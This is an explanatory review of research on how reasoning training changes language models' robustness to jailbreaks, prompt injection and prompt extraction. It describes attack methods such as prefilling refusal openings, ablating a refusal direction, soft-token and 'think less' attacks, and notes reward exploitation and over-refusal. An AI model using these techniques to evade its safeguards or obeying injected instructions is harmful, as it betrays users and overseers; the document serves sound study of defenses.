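# How reasoning training changes the adversarial robustness of language models

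## What is reasoning training, and what counts as an attack?

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as its developers intend when an attacker chooses its input to make it misbehave. The attacker of a language model may be a user who wants help the model should refuse, or someone else who has planted a command in a web page the model will read. Since late 2024, developers have trained their leading models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, in which the model works towards the answer, tries approaches and checks them. Models with this training are called reasoning models, and early examples were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Developers use the training to improve mathematics, programming and similar skills, and any effect on robustness is mostly a by-product. Researchers have reported both gains and losses in robustness, so it is important to know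 what each study compared.

### How a chat model is built

Every chat model starts as a base model, which learns in pre-training to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model continues the text it is given. It can often answer questions, because plenty of text consists of questions followed by answers, but it has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to decline them.

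In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune the base model on requests paired with good answers, then usually train it on preferences. People, or models in their place, pick the better of two answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) traces this method to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Refusal training works the same way. The developer adds harmful requests paired with refusals and ranks refusing above complying. A refusal is therefore a learned kind of answer. It comes from the same weights as everything else the model writes, and later training unrelated to safety can change those weights.

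### What reasoning training adds

The simplest kind of reasoning training is more imitation, in which developers fine-tune the model on long worked solutions that include false starts and checks. This is called distillation when another model wrote the solutions. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, which did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

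The other part of reasoning training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert and colleagues introduced. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and correct answers earn a reward. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one; for code, it runs tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its own model, describes a first version, R1-Zero, trained this way directly from the base model, without worked solutions to imitate. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew much longer, although training did not reward length.

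DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many later projects adopted. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an "advantage" that depends on how it did relative to the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8, about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. If only one of the eight answers had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65.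 If all eight are right, or all are wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate that this happens to 44% of groups of eight on a large set of mathematics problems. They also show that two popular variants differ from GRPO mainly in how they treat the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, and DAPO discards the groups in which it is zero.

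The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct and, in DeepSeek's case, on whether the model put its reasoning between the right tags. It doesn't measure harm, and the content of the chain of thought doesn't affect it. Declining to attempt a problem scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so in any group of attempts that includes a success, training mildly discourages declining. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists reduced abstention among the side effects of such training. Declining a math problem is different from refusing to help with a crime, though, and whether discouraging the first also weakens the second is an empirical question.

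Developers can add safety back in. For the full R1, DeepSeek trained a separate model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used its scores as a reward. DeepSeek applied this reward and the one for helpfulness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because longer use led R1 to exploit flaws in the learned rewards. In the same report, DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 is open to jailbreaks and that better reasoning can make a harmful plan more workable. Other developers train on safety reasoning data, examples in which the model considers in its chain of thought whether to answer, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

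### Kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input the user writes to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party targets the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a document, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, give the example of a document that tells the model to send a key to an outside address. They also test prompt extraction, in which an attacker tries to get the model to reveal confidential text from its own instructions, such as a password or a company's guidelines. Resisting these three attacks requires different abilities. To resist a jailbreak, the model has to judge whether a request is harmful. A prompt injection may ask for something harmless, so the model has to recognise that the instruction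 didn't come from the user.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. Attackers with white-box access have the model's weights and can compute how a small change to the input would alter any internal value. Anyone has this access to an open-weight model. Attackers with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the output probabilities.

The distinction between fixed and adaptive attacks matters most when judging published results. A fixed attack is a list of prompts that worked on some earlier model, so a low success rate against a new model may mean only that the list is old. An adaptive attack changes to suit the model or defence it targets. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They tuned their methods to each defence,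 using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with over 500 human participants, among others. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. For two defences that mark or repeat the trusted text in a prompt, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed injections to above 95% with adaptive attacks.

Those methods used large computing budgets, and few comparisons of reasoning models come close to that effort. Results from these comparisons are better read as measurements against particular attackers than as limits on what an attacker could do.

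### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, as scored by a stated judge. It depends as much on the judge, the prompts and the number of tries as on the model.

The judge is nearly always a program. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three small open models. A judge that looked for stock refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successes. When a language model instead scored how specific and convincing the answers were, the figure was 2.7%. Much of the gap came from trivial answers. For one model, 31 of the 50 selected answers merely translated the request back into English. More careful judges disagree too. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026)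 checked four against human labels on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. A small chat model instructed to grade the answers raised few false alarms but caught only 6% of the harmful ones.

Comparisons between models might still be valid if a judge made the same errors on every model, but they can fail when its errors differ. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), exactly half the attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. However, it leans towards false alarms on one model and towards misses on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. Comparisons of reasoning models with ordinary ones could have the same problem, because the two write differently and a judge may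 well err differently on them.

The prompts need checking as well. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. An answer to this question counts against the model, even though answering it does no harm.

An attack is more likely to succeed at least once if it gets more tries. If it works with probability p each time, independently, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At 1% per try, that is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. One study did use 392 tries, crediting one attack with 89% and a rival with 31% after allowing the first the best of 392 answers per request and the second a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned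 up, and got at least one success on 83% of them. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports that the success rate can drop sharply under a stricter standard that screens out lucky hits by requiring consistency.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that keeps sampling until something gets through had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

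A model can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, so any claim of robustness also needs an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

### Training against known attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss L(f(x), y), a measure of how far the output of model f on input x falls from the right output y. Adversarial training minimises the expected loss on the worst version of each input:

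min over f of E[ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

Here T is a set of allowed changes to the input that don't change the right answer. For a harmful request, the right answer is a refusal, and T would contain every disguise that leaves the request harmful.

Nobody can write that set down. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) note in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that the developer has to know T in advance, and that with language, developers train against the attacks they know while attackers find others. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including three built on training against attacks, and none proved robust. Reasoning is appealing partly because it might help without any list of attacks.

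### How chat models refuse

Two findings about ordinary chat models recur in the research on reasoning models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. When they compared chat models with their base models on harmful answers, the next-token probabilities differed strongly at the start and much less afterwards. They also found that a suitable opening can achieve most of the effect of refusal training on its own. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of 330 harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when they made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

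People who write example answers don't start a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, so the model has no examples of this to learn from. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it also rarely produces a harmful opening that preference training could penalise. As a result, when an attacker can supply the first words of the answer, the chat models' rate of harmful output rises from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text gets longer. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat for just six steps on 100 harmful examples raised its rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

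Qi and colleagues were able to deepen the effect by training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Models seem to have the knowledge this requires, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harm is still clearly detectable in a model's internal state far into a harmful answer, if one inserts the markers that normally open the model's turn. In October 2026, though, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treated shallowness as a known property of current models. This is a difficulty for reasoning models because their first tokens belong to the chain of thought, and the opening of the answer, where a chat model's refusal appears, may come thousands of tokens later.

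The other finding concerns activations, the lists of numbers a model computes at each token and layer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and they picked the layer and token position where it worked best. In all 13 chat models they tried, with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the component along this refusal direction largely stopped the model refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction caused over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, for example, one model declined on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. This shows that the direction causes refusals as well as correlating with them.

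Refusal has turned out to involve more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while it complies. This distinction is useful for studies of reasoning training because a model could stop refusing either because it no longer represents the request as harmful or because it complies even though it does.

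### Two opposed expectations

A chain of thought could plausibly help a model resist attacks, because a chat model has to commit to a response within a few tokens, whereas a reasoning model can first work out what a strange input means, who gave the instruction and which rule applies. Zaremba and colleagues report that more thinking time made o1 models more robust on many tasks. They compare the model to a judge and its safety rules to the law. Extra time helps a judge apply a clear law to an odd case, but it helps much less when the law is vague, as rules about harmful content often are.

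On the other hand, Wu and colleagues argue that each extra token is another chance for something secret or harmful to appear, so the risk accumulates over tokens as it does over repeated attempts. Their argument applies most directly when the attacker can read the chain of thought, but a hidden chain is still exposed if the model calls outside tools while reasoning. A longer chain also gives an attacker more places to plant a false premise or a distraction. Both arguments could hold for the same model, and which effect is larger may depend on whether the attacker needs to change the answer or only to get something into the chain.

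## Are reasoning models harder to attack than comparable models?

The simplest way to test these two expectations is to run the same attacks on a reasoning model and on a similar model without reasoning training. Several groups have done this, and the reasoning model was harder to attack in some results and easier in others. However, two released models nearly always differ in more than their reasoning training, and those other differences alone could make one model more robust than the other.

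### A small average difference and a wide spread

In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) compared three pairs of open-weight models, each with one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's QwQ-32B with its Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron 49B with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used garak, an open-source testing tool, to run 35 probes, each built around one attack technique, and sampled every probe three times per model. On average, attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53% against the others. The gap between the two groups was up to ten times as large for individual categories of attack.

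| Attack | Probes | Non-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (automated search for a jailbreak) | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial suffix (odd text after the request) | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| "Do Anything Now" role-play | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Cross-site scripting (malicious web code) | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

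The reasoning models' overall advantage is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because it depends on how many probes each category happens to contain. If the seven categories count equally, the order reverses, with 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others. If the categories are still weighted by probe count but the four cross-site scripting probes are dropped, both groups come out at about 49%.

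The results also differ between model families. In the DeepSeek pair, TAP succeeded more often against the reasoning model (81.5% for R1, 3.7% for V3), but in the Llama pair it succeeded less often (25.9% for Nemotron, 48.1% for Llama 3.3). The suffix attack followed the same pattern, with success rates of 47.4% for R1 and 0% for V3, but 0% for Nemotron and 23.1% for Llama 3.3. Each of these categories has a single probe, and the TAP percentages are all consistent with 27 outputs per model, so a handful of prompts could account for much of the gap.

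The pairs are also poorly matched. Qwen2.5-Coder is specialized for programming, which matters in tests of malicious code generation. Nemotron has 21 billion fewer parameters than Llama 3.3, and NVIDIA trained it further with its own data. Nemotron's better scores could come from that data as easily as from its reasoning.

### DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published a month after R1's release, had already found a similar conflict. It compared R1 with V3, and compared Llama 3.3 70B with R1-70b, which DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into that Llama model.

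On AirBench, a set of 5,694 harmful requests, R1-70b responded safely less often than Llama (46.0% against 52.9%), but R1 did so more often than V3 (51.6% against 38.8%). This may be because DeepSeek gave R1 a safety reward near the end of reinforcement learning, whereas R1-70b was fine-tuned by imitation, which Zhou and colleagues suspect weakened refusals Llama already had. However, on tests that asked the models to misuse a code interpreter, R1 was safe 49.6% of the time and V3 82.2%.

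Disguised jailbreaks had a lower attack success rate on both reasoning models than on their counterparts. The rate was 74.6% for R1-70b compared with 82.1% for Llama, and 73.9% for R1 compared with 84.6% for V3. So R1-70b was less safe than Llama on plain requests but safer on disguised ones. In some chains of thought, R1 flagged the danger and gave a relatively safe answer. In others, it flagged the danger but complied anyway, or the disguise misled it.

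Both reasoning models were more vulnerable than their counterparts to direct prompt injection, in which users themselves try to override the developer's instructions. The attack success rate rose from 15.8% to 33.7% in the Llama pair and from 26.5% to 34.7% in the DeepSeek pair. Indirect injection, which comes from a third party, succeeded about 60% of the time on all four models.

Counting successful attacks also doesn't measure how much each answer helps the attacker. When both models in a pair answered a harmful request, automated raters found the reasoning model's answer more helpful, and therefore more harmful. OpenAI's o3-mini was the safest model in most of these tests, but the comparison didn't include a non-reasoning counterpart for it. Company and third-party tests of deployed models often lack such a counterpart too.

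### Keeping a correct answer under pressure

Resistance to pressure is easier to score when the right answer is known. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. They followed each correct answer with eight challenges in random order, such as asking whether the model was sure, claiming expertise, insulting the model or suggesting a particular wrong answer. Suggesting a wrong answer was one of the two most effective challenges for every model.

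Their main measure gives early failures more weight:

score = Σ sᵢγⁱ, with 0 < γ < 1/2

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer in round i is correct and 0 otherwise. Because γ is below one half, an early failure lowers the score more than all later failures combined. Eight of the nine reasoning models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, the only non-reasoning model in the comparison. The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the highest accuracy before the challenges began. The effects were small to moderate, between 0.12 and 0.40 standard deviations.

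R1 beat GPT-4o on the weighted score, but its average accuracy over the rounds was slightly lower (89.9% against 91.3%), which suggests that R1's failures came later. Seven models did better than GPT-4o on both measures.

This is the most favourable result for reasoning models, but it concerns facts, not harmful requests. The nine models also came from six companies, and all initially answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did. A model that is more accurate on a subject may be harder to talk out of a correct answer, whether or not it reasons at length.

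### Two branches from one base model

A stronger comparison starts from a single base model. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used OLMo 3, whose developers release the model after each stage of training. Its Instruct branch, which answers directly, and its Think branch, which writes a chain of thought, come from the same base model with 7 billion parameters. Both branches go through imitation, then preference training, then reinforcement learning.

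Latif and colleagues gave every version the same harmful requests, 436 from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge one answer to each. The table gives the share of answers it judged unsafe.

| Training stage | SORRY-Bench: Instruct | SORRY-Bench: Think | AILuminate: Instruct | AILuminate: Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| Imitation | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
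| Preference training | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

Both finished models are far safer than the base model, but Think is less safe than Instruct. The gap is 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 points on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). Two runs of one checkpoint at the same settings differed by 0.9 and 0.6 points, less than the gap between Think and Instruct.

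The gap was already there after imitation and was smaller after reinforcement learning. In the Think branch, reinforcement learning lowered the unsafe rate on both benchmarks. If reasoning training caused the gap, the imitation stage is a more likely source than reinforcement learning. But the branches used different data and objectives throughout, and Latif and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning training.

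OLMo 3 also has five RL-Zero variants, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench were 10.3% for the variant trained to follow instructions, 20.2% for the mixed variant, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general tasks. On AILuminate, the mathematics variant's unsafe rate was 39.2%, slightly higher than the base model's 35.4%. Safety evidently depends heavily on what the reinforcement learning rewards. However, these results can't show whether reinforcement learning destroys refusals, because the base model had not been trained to refuse.

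### Scoring the chain and the answer separately

A model can write harmful instructions in its chain of thought and then refuse in its answer, so Latif and colleagues use three measures. "Ans" covers only the final answer, "Any" counts an output as unsafe if either the chain or the answer is unsafe on its own, and "Full" covers the whole output taken together. The figures above are Ans rates. The Any rate matters for open-weight models because their users can read the chain.

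Reasoning models are at a built-in disadvantage on the Any measure. For a model without a chain of thought, Any equals Ans, but a reasoning model can fail in either its chain of thought or its answer. A reasoning model can therefore have a higher Any rate even if its answers are equally safe.

Whether a model's reasoning chain is less safe than its answer depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues found that R1's chains were safe in 18.9% of their jailbreak tests and its answers in 33.2%. Latif and colleagues found that the chains of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B were unsafe 15.5% of the time and its answers 20.0% of the time.

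Counting missing answers as safe can understate how often a model is unsafe, because a model that runs out of space while thinking hasn't refused. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, finished only 63.8% of its AILuminate answers. Of those, 18.3% were unsafe, but the rate would fall to 11.7% if every missing answer counted as safe.

The researchers' repair method, ESPG, repeatedly makes 30 randomly altered copies of a model and moves the model's weights towards the copies that a judge scores as safest and most helpful. It also limits how far the weights drift from their starting values. On VibeThinker-3B, ESPG cut the Full unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9% using 30 training prompts, with almost no loss in mathematics performance. However, the same Claude model was the judge in both training and testing.

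### The same weights with thinking on and off

Qwen3 lets users turn thinking on or off, so Latif and colleagues could compare the two modes without changing the model. They tested four sizes with three judges. Each cell gives the rate with thinking off, then on.

| Model size | Claude Haiku 4.5, both benchmarks | Llama Guard 2, AILuminate | SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% → 52.8% | 20.1% → 33.3% | 68.8% → 82.8% |
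| 1.7B | 31.7% → 40.8% | 9.3% → 21.8% | 50.6% → 72.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% → 18.9% | 4.3% → 10.1% | 31.3% → 53.2% |
| 8B | 18.3% → 20.0% | 3.6% → 9.1% | 37.1% → 58.6% |

Thinking raised the rate in all twelve comparisons, but the size of the increase depends on the judge. For the 8B model, the rate rose by 1.7 points with Claude as the judge and by 21.5 points with SORRY-Bench's judge. The smaller increase falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0535).

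Two other studies also found Qwen3 less safe with thinking on. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) studies self-jailbreaking, in which a model's own chain of thought leads it to comply with a harmful request. It used 2,000 harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Thinking raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B. *Beyond SFT* (2025) used a different set of adversarial questions and also found the 8B model less safe with thinking on.

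*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, but found a different pattern. Thinking increased risk in the 0.6B and 235B models but reduced it in the mid-sized ones, which refused more often and gave less usable harmful advice. The study used a different set of 1,128 requests and graded how dangerous and how practical each answer was, whereas the other studies mostly counted answers as safe or unsafe. Neither difference alone clearly explains the conflicting results, so the effect of thinking on mid-sized Qwen3 models remains unsettled.

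Whether thinking is on or off matters less when the attacker can choose the wording. Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, including appeals to authority, ciphers and translations. The most effective style for each model succeeded 92.6% to 95.3% of the time with thinking off and 97.9% to 99.1% with it on.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict comes from mixing plain and disguised requests. R1-70b did worse than Llama on plain requests and better on disguised ones, and VibeThinker-3B shows a similar reversal. It complied with 38.5% of plain SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 28.2% for Qwen2.5-3B, its non-reasoning counterpart. Under the most effective rewording, VibeThinker-3B complied 58.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-3B 94.3%. Reasoning might help a model recognise a disguised request even if the training has made it more willing to answer a plain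 one. However, VibeThinker's unfinished answers may account for part of the difference, and two smaller reasoning models showed no such advantage. They complied over 90% of the time under their most effective rewordings.

The comparison also depends on which model the reasoning model was trained from. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. On one set of adversarial prompts, the safety score was 80% for the instruction-tuned models and 20% for the distilled ones. One pair was DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B Qwen model and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. According to DeepSeek's R1 report, however, the distilled model was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model for mathematics. That model never had the chat model's refusals, so distillation could not have removed them.

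Kini and colleagues also found that the kind of training matters. On prompts likely to draw out abusive language, the toxicity score was 17.7% for instruction-tuned models, 20.3% for distilled models, 31.4% for models trained with GRPO and 41.9% for models trained to imitate worked solutions. The last group also refused 82.7% of harmless moral questions and answered almost no factual questions correctly, which looks more like general damage than a specific loss of safety. Distilled models leaked less private information than the instruction-tuned ones. Averaging over all "reasoning models" combines these effects, and also mixes models that had safety training after their reasoning training with models that didn't.

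Differences in how attack success is judged also contribute to the conflicting results. Nguyen and colleagues used three scoring methods and got average success rates of 68.3%, 26.8% and 20.0% across all their attacks and models. That range is much larger than most of the gaps between reasoning models and their counterparts.

Even well-matched models can differ by chance in which jailbreaks work on them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how often a jailbreak that was reliable on one model carried over to another. The rate was 0.609 for models trained by the same recipe and 0.587 for models from different recipes, and it reached 0.750 only for the closest pairs, which shared a base model. In a study with one pair and a few attacks, ordinary variation can therefore look like an effect of reasoning.

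### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off controls for more than the other designs, because the weights and all training, including any safety training, stay the same. Most of the evidence from this comparison suggests that thinking makes Qwen3 somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests. But it measures the effect of using a chain of thought, not of the training that produced it. If reasoning training weakened refusals equally in both modes, the comparison would show no difference. The developers' safety training may also have covered one mode better than the other.

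Turning thinking off in a hybrid model does not stop it from reasoning completely. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per competition problem with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on. Comparing the two modes also doesn't show when the model settles on its response. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that this often happens early in the chain.

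The OLMo 3 branches come closest to isolating the effect of reasoning training, since they share a base model and have matching stages, but their data differ. Testing for reasoning-induced misalignment, a loss of safety caused by reasoning training, would require a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. Researchers would give one copy only reasoning training and another the same amount of ordinary training, then test both against plain and adaptive attacks. They would repeat the whole procedure several times to separate the effect from chance.

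## Does more thinking time make a model more robust?

Researchers can vary how long a model thinks, which changes its inference-time compute (the computation it uses while answering). This gives them more points to compare than switching thinking on or off. If reasoning protects a model from attacks, longer thinking should make it more robust, and a developer could give an agent more thinking time for sensitive tasks such as handling payments. The evidence supports this prediction for some attacks but not others, and much depends on how clear the rule is that the model has to follow.

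### The original experiments on o1

The claim that more thinking time makes a model more robust goes back to January 2025, when Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested o1-preview and o1-mini. They didn't train the models against the attacks, and they raised thinking time with the same setting that improves o1's performance in mathematics. For most tasks, they plotted the attack success rate against the model's thinking time and the attacker's effort, measured for example by the length of the attack or the number of tries.

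Many of the experiments used arithmetic because success is easy to score. The prompt contained a problem, such as a two-digit multiplication, a marked block of text, and an instruction to ignore the block. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the block with examples that all end in the wrong answer, hoping the model will continue the pattern. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as thinking time grew. In one chain of thought, the model noted that 22 examples all gave 42 and considered answering 42 as well. It then concluded that the examples were inside the block it should ignore, and did the multiplication.

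On some tasks, the attack success rate rose with more thinking before it fell. One attack told the model to multiply the correct answer by seven. It mostly failed when the model did very little thinking, probably because the model couldn't carry out the extra step. With a bit more thinking, the model could follow the attacker's instruction, and with more still, it could recognize that it shouldn't. A low success rate at low effort can therefore mean that the model isn't capable enough to do what the attacker wants.

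The researchers also built an automated attacker, in which a smaller reasoning model wrote an attack, read the target's response and tried again, up to 25 times. It made up error messages, redefined the word "ignore" and once counted from 1 to 41 to try to get the target to answer 42. Giving the target more thinking time also reduced this attacker's success on arithmetic.

Soft-token attacks are stronger. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker with access to the weights can insert soft tokens, which are embeddings that match no real token, and tune them until the wrong answer becomes likely. Ordinary users of o1 can't do this, so the test was meant to give a rough idea of the worst case. With no limit on the size or number of soft tokens, the attack soon succeeded almost every time. Under tighter limits, thinking longer helped on nearly all the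 tasks, but attacks with enough soft tokens still worked well at the longest thinking times tested.

To test prompt injection, the researchers gave the model a factual question and a web page that contained the answer, and added instructions to the page telling the model to output "COMPROMISED". When the model had enough time to think, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. The attacker could only add instructions, not change the facts on the page. False facts would be a different problem, because there would be no instruction for the model to notice and reject.

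More thinking time helped least against altered images. A version of o1 with vision classified photographs whose pixels had been changed slightly to fool Google's Bard. Its accuracy improved with thinking time, but the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025).

### Human attackers

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of thinking time, without telling them which level they were attacking. The attackers looked for prompts that produced prohibited content on four subjects, including extremism and self-harm, until they had 20 that worked for each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels, which gave 80 transferred prompts per level.

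| Thinking level | Transferred prompts that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level of thinking time as at the lowest, with the chance of success per attempt falling from about 9% to about 4%. They still found their 20 prompts at every level. The improvement was also uneven, since the three middle levels took about the same number of attempts. With 80 prompts per level, the transfer rates have a margin of error of roughly ten points, which is too large to distinguish the top three levels.

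### Clear rules and ambiguous ones

How much thinking helped on harmful requests depended on what the attacker could change. The researchers combined 60 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with 35 known jailbreaks, and scored each request by the worst tenth of the model's responses. This approximates an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best. Robustness rose almost steadily with thinking time.

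There was little sign that more thinking time helped against the automated attacker, which could reword the request freely. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking time. More thinking also didn't clearly help against many-shot attacks when the researchers put the requests in the past tense. Those attacks succeeded up to 25% of the time.

Zaremba and colleagues explain this exception by distinguishing unambiguous rules from ambiguous ones. A rule is unambiguous if a simple test shows whether the model broke it. In the arithmetic tasks, the test is whether the model outputs 42. Rules about harmful content are often ambiguous, and even human judges disagree about whether an answer breaks them. Many requests are also dual-use, meaning the same information has both harmless and harmful uses. The automated attacker usually began by removing the bad intent from the request.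 For example, it turned one request for help avoiding detection into a general question about privacy technology. The model could answer that question without breaking its rules, but the judge compared the answer with the original request and counted the attack as successful.

Some of these successful attacks therefore reflect a difference between the judge's criteria and the model's rules. For example, one past-tense request asked how people used to plagiarise academic work without getting caught. The model described copying without attribution and similar practices, and the judge scored the answer as unsafe even though it contained nothing illegal. But an answer that the rules allow can still help an attacker. If harmless-looking questions can extract useful help, the problem is in the rules, and giving the model more time to apply them won't fix it.

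This may also be why the fixed jailbreaks gave a better result. Many jailbreaks disguise a request without changing what it asks for, so a model that works out what the prompt means has a clear reason to refuse. The automated attacker, however, could change the request itself.

The paper lists four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

1. The model can separate its input into parts, so that it can tell instructions from data and knows which instructions take priority.
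2. A specification exists that sets out what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows this specification.
4. The model can apply it to particular cases, including cases unlike those in its training.

Thinking time addresses only the fourth condition, and Zaremba and colleagues say it isn't a complete solution even there. The arithmetic tests largely meet the other three conditions because the prompt marks the untrusted text and states the rule in one sentence. This makes the tests close to the best case for thinking time, and deployed models often don't have such clear prompts.

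### Attacks on thinking time itself

If thinking protects a model, an attacker can try to make it think less. The "think less" attack adds a prompt found by human testers to a many-shot attack with 64 examples. It often succeeded more than the many-shot attack alone. It was much more effective on o1-mini, whose thinking time it cut significantly, than on o1-preview. Defenders can use a monitor to flag unusually short chains of thought.

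The researchers checked whether their other attacks also worked by reducing the model's thinking time. Mostly they didn't, since thinking time usually stayed about the same under attack and sometimes increased.

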